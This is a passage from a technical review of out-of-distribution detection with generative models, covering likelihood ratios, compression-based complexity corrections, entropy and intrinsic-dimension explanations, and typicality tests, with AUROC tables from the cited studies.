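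The near-OOD tests are more informative. They use short requests to digital assistants, with some types of request as ID data and others as OOD data. The last column of the table gives results for a method by Podolskiy and colleagues that uses the Mahalanobis distance and the class labels of the ID data.

| Dataset | Raw likelihood, Llama 2 7B | Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B | Mahalanobis distance with labels |
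|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio beats the method that uses labels on SNIPS and nearly matches it on ROSTD, so language may be an exception to the usual advantage of discriminative detectors. But the ratio does much worse than that method on CLINC150, which has 150 ID classes, compared with 5 for SNIPS and 13 for ROSTD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels carry more information when there are many classes. They also attribute the ratio's success to the size of modern language models, because an earlier study with GPT-2 found that the ratio did worse than another method. In their own experiments, however, moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference on these datasets.

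Spam detection shows that the ratio can do worse than raw likelihood when the assumption about outliers is wrong. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio scored 0.991 on the Enron email dataset, against 0.721 for raw likelihood, but only 0.866 on text messages, against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages are not ordinary language and the pretrained model represents them poorly. When they fine-tuned the second model on spam, the ratio reached 1.000 on the text messages, but this required labelled examples of the outliers.

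Dividing has another drawback in a related task, detecting AI-written text. Detectors that rely on raw likelihood for this task tend to flag formal human writing by mistake. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) divided by the likelihood under a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on human text, and AUROC on one set of human writing rose from 0.838 to 0.992 at the best weighting. But the detector became worse at recognizing text from different AI generators.

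Short questions were even harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, with competition problems as ID data and general yes-or-no questions as OOD data. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130. They then had the model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.751. But in one test of a model fine-tuned on law, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.005. The ratio for the answer alone was more dependable, though its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.99 across the tests.

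## Correcting for image simplicity

Most of the likelihood ratios above require training a second model. An ordinary image compressor can replace that model, because an image's likelihood and its compressed file size both depend largely on how simple the image is.

### How closely likelihood follows simplicity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of images from twelve datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest average likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, MNIST digits, clothing, house numbers and then CIFAR-10 itself. Faces, traffic signs and small ImageNet photographs scored lower, and random noise scored lowest. Likelihood generally fell as images became busier, and models trained on FashionMNIST gave similar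 results.

In a second experiment, Serrà and colleagues changed only the complexity of the images. They averaged random noise over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, 4 by 4 and so on up to 32 by 32, then enlarged the result to the original size. Larger blocks make a simpler image, and the likelihood rose steadily with block size.

An image's complexity could in principle be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest possible description. No algorithm can compute this length, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound on it. Serrà and colleagues defined $L(x)$ as the compressed size in bits divided by the number of pixel values, and measured it with PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer format FLIF. The correlation between $L(x)$ and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

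These correlations pool all the datasets, and a strong correlation is easier to get with flat images and random noise at the two extremes. But Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the same pattern within the CIFAR-10 test set. They ranked its images by likelihood and by JPEG file size, with the smallest files first. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer.

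Lu and colleagues then retrained Glow and iGPT on a single image, the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest likelihood. The new rankings of the test images still correlated with the original ones at 0.84 or more for Glow and 0.94 or more for iGPT. The models therefore can't have learned their preference for simple images from simple training examples. The one clear exception among the networks tested was DINOv2, an image encoder whose density ranking was almost unrelated to most of the others. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, since DINOv2 was designed for much larger ones.

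In flows, the preference for simple images is visible in the vector $z$. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, simplified some CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels, added noise to others, and passed them all through five kinds of flow. Simpler images landed closer to the centre of the distribution over $z$, where the density is highest. They also had a higher volume term in the three flows where that term can vary. Osada and colleagues hypothesise that any distribution over $z$ with a peak will have this effect, but they derive the relationship partly from their own measurements.

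### Subtracting the size of the compressed file

The score of Serrà and colleagues subtracts the complexity from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S_{\text{complexity}}(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A higher value means the input is more likely to be out-of-distribution, the reverse of the scores defined earlier. The score has no parameters to tune and needs no training beyond that of the generative model.

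Suppose a model trained on detailed photographs needs 10,000 bits to encode a new photograph of the same kind, while a compressor needs 14,000. An image of a house number takes 7,000 bits with the model and 8,000 with the compressor. Raw likelihood ranks the house number as more ordinary because the model needs fewer bits to encode it. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives corrected scores of −4,000 for the photograph and −1,000 for the house number, so the house number now ranks as more suspicious. The model has learned a good deal about photographs that the compressor doesn't capture, but much less about house numbers.

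Serrà and colleagues interpret the score as a likelihood ratio. An ideal code stores an image of probability $p$ in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a compressor that produces a file of $L$ bits in effect assigns the image a probability of $2^{-L}$. The score is then the logarithm of the compressor's probability divided by the trained model's probability. The compressor serves the same purpose as Ren's background model or Schirrmeister's model of web images, except that it is designed for images of every kind.

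Under this interpretation, a score above zero is a reason to flag an input, because the compressor fits it better than the model does. In the invented example, that rule would accept both images. Serrà and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold from the scores of the training images, which avoids this problem. The table gives their AUROC results for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Glow, likelihood alone | Glow, PNG | Glow, JPEG2000 | Glow, FLIF | PixelCNN++, likelihood alone | PixelCNN++, FLIF |
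|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The correction reverses the failure on simple images such as digits and house numbers. It also helps on most other datasets, but TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 remain difficult, especially for PixelCNN++. With FashionMNIST as ID data, AUROC was at least 0.997 on every dataset except MNIST. On MNIST, AUROC depended heavily on the compressor. For Glow, it was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

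Serrà and colleagues conclude that better compressors tend to give better results. Yet JPEG2000, which was no better than guessing on that pair, beat FLIF on SVHN, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 when Glow was trained on CIFAR-10. A user without examples of the outliers would have no clear way to choose between the two compressors. Serrà and colleagues also found that larger models did better, with AUROC on SVHN rising from 0.783 to 0.950 when they doubled the number of steps in Glow. But elsewhere they list 0.950 as the result for FLIF and 0.787 for PNG, so a change of compressor may account for most of the rise.

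### Reruns and the opposite direction

Raw likelihood works when the outliers are more complex than the ID data, so a correction should at least not make detection worse in those cases. Serrà and colleagues did not test a model trained on SVHN, but Osada and colleagues did, as did Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* and Kim and Yoon (2026) in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The table gives the AUROC of the complexity score in each study, with the ID data named first in each column heading.

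| Study | Model | Compressor | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | Glow | FLIF | 0.950 | 0.863 | not tested |
| Osada and colleagues | Flow | JPEG2000 | 0.941 | 0.528 | 0.081 |
| Kamkari and colleagues | Spline flow | Smallest of several files | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Kim and Yoon | ResFlow | PNG | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 |
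| Kim and Yoon | Glow | PNG | 0.872 | 0.557 | 0.527 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is large in all the reruns, but none comes near the original result on CelebA. In the last column, raw likelihood scored 0.987 for Kamkari's flow and above 0.99 for both of Kim and Yoon's, so the correction made detection much worse in two of these three cases. Detailed outliers have large files, and subtracting a large file size makes them look ordinary. Kamkari and colleagues even tried different weights on the complexity term and reported the best one.

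Serrà and colleagues expected the score to work in this direction too, because they thought a compressor made for all images would predict complex outliers better than a model trained on something else. Only the ResFlow result fits this expectation. Kamkari and colleagues argue that researchers have tuned such corrections to the well-known failures and left out the easy pairs, where the corrections make detection worse.

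Osada and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the pairs of file size and $\log p_z(f(x))$ in the ID training data, rather than adding the two quantities. They then flag any input whose pair is unusual, which can catch images that are too complex as well as too simple. With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.935 on SVHN and 0.999 on CelebA. But when Kim and Yoon repeated the method with their own ResFlow and PNG compression, AUROC was 0.892 on SVHN and only 0.405 on CelebA, so the CelebA result seems to depend on details of the model or the compressor.

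### Splitting likelihood into divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why simplicity matters so much with a standard identity from information theory. Let $P$ be the distribution of the ID data, $Q$ that of the OOD data, and $p_\theta$ the density of the trained model $P_\theta$. The average log-likelihoods are

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta) - H(P)$$

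$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The entropy $H$ is the average number of bits a perfect model of the data would need. The KL divergence is the number of extra bits needed because the model differs from the data's true distribution. Training on $P$ reduces the divergence for $P$ but cannot change either entropy. OOD data gets the higher average likelihood whenever its entropy is lower than that of $P$ by more than its divergence is higher. This can happen even with a perfect model of $P$, as in the earlier example of independent Gaussian values.

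In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments with Glow, SVHN images took an average of 7,339 bits under the model trained on CIFAR-10 and 6,319 under the model trained on SVHN. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 6,319 bits, and the CIFAR-10 model uses an average of at least 1,020 excess bits per SVHN image. CIFAR-10 test images took an average of 10,641 bits under the CIFAR-10 model. If the entropy of SVHN is close to 6,319 bits, that model would have to use more than about 4,300 excess bits per SVHN image before SVHN images became less likely than CIFAR-10 images.

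A difference in averages does not by itself mean that most individual images rank in the wrong order. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean, to show when it does. Let $\mu$ be the average amount by which the log-likelihood of a random OOD input exceeds that of a random ID input, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of this difference. When $\mu$ is positive, the OOD input has the higher log-likelihood with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. The AUROC of raw likelihood is therefore at most $\sigma^2/\mu^2$, a bound of about 0.06 when $\mu$ is four standard deviations.

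The same identity shows why dividing by a second model helps. If the second model $R$ has density $r$, the average log-ratio on the OOD data is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

The entropy of the incoming data cancels in the ratio, whether $R$ is a model of perturbed images, a model of web images or a compressor. The remaining terms depend on how well each model fits the data, so the ratio can still fail if $R$ fits the outliers much worse than it fits the ID data.

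Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions. They also acknowledge that entropy can't be the whole explanation. If the model were perfect and the ID and OOD images never overlapped, the OOD data would have infinite divergence and zero likelihood. Real models assign the OOD images high likelihoods, so imperfect fit must be part of the cause.

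### Adding noise to raise the entropy

Kim and Yoon's method acts on the entropy directly, using random noise to raise it where it is too low. In a first test, they added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN outliers. AUROC for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels.

They also prove a lower bound on the gap in average log-likelihood between clean ID data and noisy OOD data. For images with $d$ pixel values and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with entropies in natural-log units, the gap is at least

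$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

More noise raises the bound. The divergence of the OOD data doesn't appear in the bound because it is unknown, and the proof uses only the fact that this divergence cannot be negative.

In practice, OOD inputs aren't labeled, so a detector can't add noise to those alone. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore makes the noise depend on how closely an input resembles the training data. A ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet computes a feature vector for the input. SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between this vector and the stored vectors of the ID training images, then adds noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to the input. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value they used in most experiments, the standard deviation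 is 0.04 for an input with similarity 0.9 and 0.2 for one with similarity 0.5. The final score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image.

The table gives AUROC for ResFlow. In the noise-only version, the flow receives random noise of the chosen strength (with $\alpha = 0.1$) instead of the image. The last column uses the similarity $\lambda$ alone as the score.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
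|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM works in both directions, unlike the complexity score, but similarity alone matched or beat it on nine of the ten pairs in the study and came within 0.001 on the tenth. The noise-only version shows that the pretrained network does nearly all of the detecting. A flow assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise, so its output mostly recovers the noise strength, which the similarity had already determined. Kim and Yoon take this result as evidence that entropy, not image content, determines how a flow ranks images, and they do not claim that SPEM beats similarity.

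Another experiment tested whether the flow adds anything when the similarity signal is weak. It replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the combined method scored 0.816. This is better than the artificial similarity alone, but raw likelihood scored 0.997, so adding the noisy signal made the likelihood detector worse.

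### High density with almost no probability

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 never produces pictures of house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than its own training images. Kamkari and colleagues sought to explain both facts. The probability that a model generates a sample from a region is roughly the region's density multiplied by its volume, so a model can almost never generate samples from a region with enormous density if the region's volume is small enough.

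They measure this volume through local intrinsic dimension (LID). Images with $d$ pixel values are points in a $d$-dimensional space, but realistic images probably lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions. The LID of a point is the dimension of the surface that contains it, or roughly the number of independent ways to change the image slightly while keeping it realistic. For example, although paper has two dimensions, a point on a circle drawn on it has an LID of 1 because the point can move only along the circle. A plain image has a lower LID than a detailed one because it has fewer features that can vary.

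Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first represents the ID data and contains nearly all the probability, $1-\delta$. It has standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third, so it is shaped like a thin sheet with an LID of 2. The second represents the outliers and contains the tiny remaining probability $\delta$. It is wide in only one direction, like a thin thread, and has an LID of 1. The density at the centre of the second Gaussian, divided by the density at the centre of the first, is

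$$\frac{p(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p(\mu_{\text{in}})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

If $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the density on the thread is about 1,000 times the density on the sheet, even though only one sample in a million comes from the thread. The effect can be far stronger with images, because each further dimension that the outliers lack multiplies their density by $\sigma/\varepsilon$. If that factor is only 10 but the outliers have 100 fewer dimensions, their density can be higher than that of the inliers even when their total probability is $10^{-99}$.

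This also explains the asymmetry between datasets. Outliers with a higher LID than the ID data would occupy a larger volume, so if they also had a high density, they would hold a large share of the probability and the model would often generate them. The model doesn't, so their density must be low. The argument shows how a model can assign simple outliers a high density without generating them, but not why it does so. To explain why, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work, including Schirrmeister and colleagues' work on low-level features.

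### The two-threshold test

To estimate LID with a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the singular values of the Jacobian of the map from $z$ to the image, which measure how much the image changes when $z$ moves slightly in different directions. The LID is the number of singular values above a cut-off $\tau$. For diffusion models, they add a little noise to many copies of the image and record the direction in which the network would move each copy to make it more probable. These directions point back towards the surface, so the number of independent ones is the number of dimensions the surface lacks. Subtracting it from $d$ gives the LID.

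The cut-off $\tau$ is chosen so that the average dimension estimate on ID training images matches that of a simpler method, which finds the dimension of small neighbourhoods in the training data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the calibrated cut-off gave an AUROC of 0.936, while two fixed cut-offs gave 0.730 and 0.737.

The test itself has two steps:

1. If the log-likelihood is below a threshold $\psi_L$, flag the input as OOD.
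2. If the log-likelihood passes but the LID is below a second threshold $\psi_{\text{LID}}$, flag the input too, since its high density covers only a tiny volume.

The test accepts an input only if both values are high. The table gives AUROC for each part and for the combination.

| ID data | OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, LID | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, LID | Diffusion, both |
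|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.996 |

LID alone fails exactly where likelihood succeeds, and combining them works in both directions. Computing the two values requires no second model, outside compressor or examples of outliers. However, the combined result in every row equals the better of the two separate results, which is less impressive given how Kamkari and colleagues calculate AUROC. Many pairs of thresholds can produce the same false-alarm rate, and for each rate they use the pair that catches the most outliers, which requires knowing which inputs are outliers. Because one threshold can be set so low that it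 rejects nothing, the combination can hardly score below the better of its parts.

A practical detector would have to set both thresholds from ID data, for instance so that each rejects 2.5% of ID inputs. The reported AUROC does not measure how well such a detector would perform. It might still do well on these pairs, since scatterplots of the two values show clear separation for FashionMNIST and MNIST.

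Images generated by the models provide stronger evidence for the explanation. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to its own samples, and likelihood separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.014. The two-threshold test raised the AUROC to 0.950. A poor match between the model and the real CIFAR-10 images can't explain the failure, because the samples come from the model's own distribution. Why models assign their own samples such low likelihoods remains an open question.

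LID and compressed file size appear to measure much the same property. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) notes that researchers commonly use PNG file size as a stand-in for LID. It also reports a strong correlation between a diffusion model's log-likelihood and PNG file size. The model's highest-density samples were cartoons and blurry pictures with little fine detail.

### When ID and OOD images are equally complex

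Suppose the earlier invented example also included an OOD photograph with a 14,000-bit file, the same size as the ID photograph's. If the model needs 10,300 bits to encode it, its complexity score is −3,700, compared with −4,000 for the ID photograph. The 300-bit difference equals the difference in raw likelihood because the correction subtracts 14,000 bits from both scores.

Subtracting file size can still help across a whole dataset. Complexity varies from image to image within both the ID and the OOD data, which can hide a small average difference in how well the model fits them. The subtraction removes some of this variation. This may be why it improved Serrà and colleagues' Glow from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA, although file size alone scored 0.414. How much variation the subtraction removes depends on the compressor. When Lu and colleagues corrected Glow's likelihood with JPEG file size,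 the new ranking of CIFAR-10 test images still correlated with simplicity at 0.96. Ordinary JPEG discards fine detail and produces small files, so subtracting its file size probably corrects for too little.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are nearly equal in complexity, since file size alone gives an AUROC of 0.483 between them. For PixelCNN++ with FLIF, the correction raised AUROC only from 0.526 to 0.535. The Glow result was higher, at 0.736, but part of it comes from overfitting. Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution side of every comparison, and the same Glow score separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618.

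In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition, the entropy terms cancel even without a second model if the ID data and the outliers have equal entropy. The gap in average log-likelihood is then $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta)$, so raw likelihood should work if the model fits the outliers clearly worse than the ID data. Raw likelihood's AUROC of about 0.5 on CIFAR-100 suggests that a model trained on CIFAR-10 fits both datasets almost equally well, a problem that correcting for entropy can't fix.

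SPEM relies on its pretrained features in this situation. Kim and Yoon did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but they did test MNIST digits against altered copies. Rotating a digit hardly changes its entropy, and on rotated digits SPEM scored 0.618 and similarity alone scored 0.620. On digits covered in simulated fog, which changes the entropy considerably, both scored above 0.999.

The two-threshold test helps little when the two datasets have similar LIDs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it raised the flow's AUROC from 0.521 to 0.562 and the diffusion model's from 0.528 to 0.560. With the datasets swapped, the flow's AUROC rose only from 0.490 to 0.491. These small gains are weak evidence, because the calculation always keeps the best pairs of thresholds. The flow also had difficulty with FashionMNIST against handwritten letters, with an AUROC of 0.596, although the same model reached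 0.951 against handwritten digits.

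## Testing whether an input is typical

Kamkari and colleagues' test rejects some inputs with high likelihoods, but it needs an estimate of each input's local dimension. A simpler test rejects inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. Rejecting high likelihoods makes sense because nearly all samples from a distribution fall in a region called the typical set, which in high dimensions need not contain the points of highest density.

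### Where samples from a Gaussian fall

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a sample has the same number of values, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared distance from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squares, which has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, and almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin.

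The log-density at distance $r$ from the origin is $-r^2/2$ plus a constant, so density is highest at the origin. The log-density there is about 1,536 nats (natural-log units) above that of an ordinary sample. The samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, which puts the origin's log-density about 39 standard deviations above their average.

Few samples fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Halving the distance from 55.4 to 27.7 raises the density by a factor of $e^{1152}$ but shrinks the volume of a thin shell at that distance by a factor of $2^{3071}$, or about $e^{2129}$. A sample is therefore about $e^{977}$ times less likely to fall in the shell at the smaller distance.

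Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that the same effect causes the failure on images. Their 2018 model of FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but never generated one. They therefore proposed to test whether inputs belong to the typical set. Its formal definition uses the entropy $H$, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples from the distribution. A sequence of $N$ independent draws is typical, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

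$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H \right| \leq \epsilon$$

For a single draw from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the condition becomes $\frac{1}{2}\left|d - \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2\right| \leq \epsilon$. The inputs that satisfy it lie in a thin shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ around $\mu$.

Long sequences of independent draws almost always satisfy the definition. A single draw from the Gaussian does too, because its 3,072 independent values act as a long sequence. But the pixels in a photograph are not independent. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) say they know of no comparable guarantee for general distributions such as natural images, so the log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs may vary much more than the Gaussian example suggests.

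### Testing a batch

The test statistic of Nalisnick and colleagues is the gap between the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of $M$ inputs and an estimate $\hat{H}$ of the model's entropy:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m;\theta) - \hat{H} \right|$$

They estimate the entropy by averaging $-\log p(x;\theta)$ over the training images. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of size $M$, with replacement, from 5,000 held-out ID images, compute $\hat{\epsilon}$ for each batch, and take the 99th percentile. This bootstrap procedure needs no OOD data. The threshold flags about 1% of ID batches if the held-out images are representative of future ones.

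Larger batches make the test stronger because averages vary less than single values. Suppose ID images take 10,000 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and OOD images average 7,000. If the ID values follow a Gaussian, the 99% threshold for a single image is about 5,150 bits from the mean, so an average OOD image, 3,000 bits away, passes. The mean of 25 ID images has a standard deviation of only 400 bits, which lowers the threshold to about 1,030 bits, so a batch of 25 OOD images with a mean near 7,000 fails.

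The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. It flagged at most 5% of ID batches in these experiments.

| Model | ID data | OOD data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
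| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The typicality test can detect a batch of ten house-number images from SVHN, even though raw likelihood ranks such images above in-distribution ones. A t-test on the log-likelihoods did about as well, flagging 44% of SVHN batches of two. The benefit therefore seems to come more from checking for likelihoods that are either too high or too low than from the details of the bootstrap.

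Batch testing assumes that all the inputs in a batch share one source, which a stream of user uploads, for example, may not satisfy. Large batches also expose the model's own errors. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the probability of an ID batch falling outside the typical set is at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\mathrm{Var}_P[\log p_\theta(x)]\right)$$

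when $H$ is the entropy of the true distribution $P$. The variance term shrinks as the batch grows, but the divergence between the data and the model stays.

Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan measured the effect on tabular data in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). They used a generative model that can calculate many probabilities exactly, and calibrated the test on the model's own samples to give 5% false alarms. On real ID data, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% for single inputs to 75% for batches of 1,000, while the detection rate rose from 12% to 85%. Calibrating on held-out ID data, as Nalisnick and colleagues do, should avoid most of these false alarms.

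### Single inputs and matching likelihoods

A detector that protects a classifier usually has to judge inputs one at a time. Morningstar and colleagues tested the single-input version of the typicality test with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. It raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.064 with raw likelihood to 0.870. This removes the reversal, but many images are still ranked wrongly.

Some of the errors come from ordinary images with extreme likelihoods. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) ranked a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images by typicality score. The images ranked most suspicious were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which had even higher likelihoods than the SVHN house numbers. The least likely images also came from CIFAR-10. A two-sided threshold therefore rejects the extremes of CIFAR-10 before it rejects most of SVHN.

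The test has a more basic limit, which *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) also points out. The score depends only on an input's likelihood, so it cannot separate two datasets with the same distribution of likelihoods, however large the batches are. Whether the likelihoods overlap depends on the model as well as the data. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihoods of NotMNIST letters overlapped almost perfectly with those of the clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of batches at every size. The VAE gave the letters clearly different likelihoods, and the test flagged 99% of batches of two.

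OOD inputs can even look more typical than ID inputs. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out faces did. Any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would have rejected the faces too.

Distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was nearly as difficult, and the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. Nalisnick and colleagues mistakenly attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. Morningstar and colleagues note that both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images but have no class labels in common.

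### Measuring more than the likelihood

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, so two groups of images can have the same likelihood even when both terms differ. Suppose the terms are about −4,400 and 9,400 for ID images, and −4,900 and 9,900 for OOD images. Each term differs by 500 between the groups, but both sums are about 5,000, so neither raw likelihood nor a typicality test separates the groups.

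Morningstar and colleagues' method, density of states estimation (DoSE), checks several such quantities. In physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value, such as an energy. DoSE measures how common each value is among the training data. For every statistic $T_j$, it fits a one-dimensional density $\hat{q}_j$ to the training values by placing a small bump at each value and adding the bumps together. The score is

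$$S_{\text{DoSE}}(x) = \sum_j \log \hat{q}_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

For Glow, the three statistics are the log-likelihood and its two terms. For a VAE, there are five:

- the KL term from the training objective
- the cross-entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior
- the entropy of the encoder's distribution
- the expected log-likelihood of the reconstruction
- a tighter estimate of $\log p(x)$ based on 16 samples

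Adding the log-densities treats the statistics as independent, but one of Glow's three statistics is the sum of the other two. A second version of DoSE avoids this assumption by using a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the training data from all the statistics together. The table gives single-input AUROC for Glow.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Typicality | DoSE, summed densities | DoSE, SVM |
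|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

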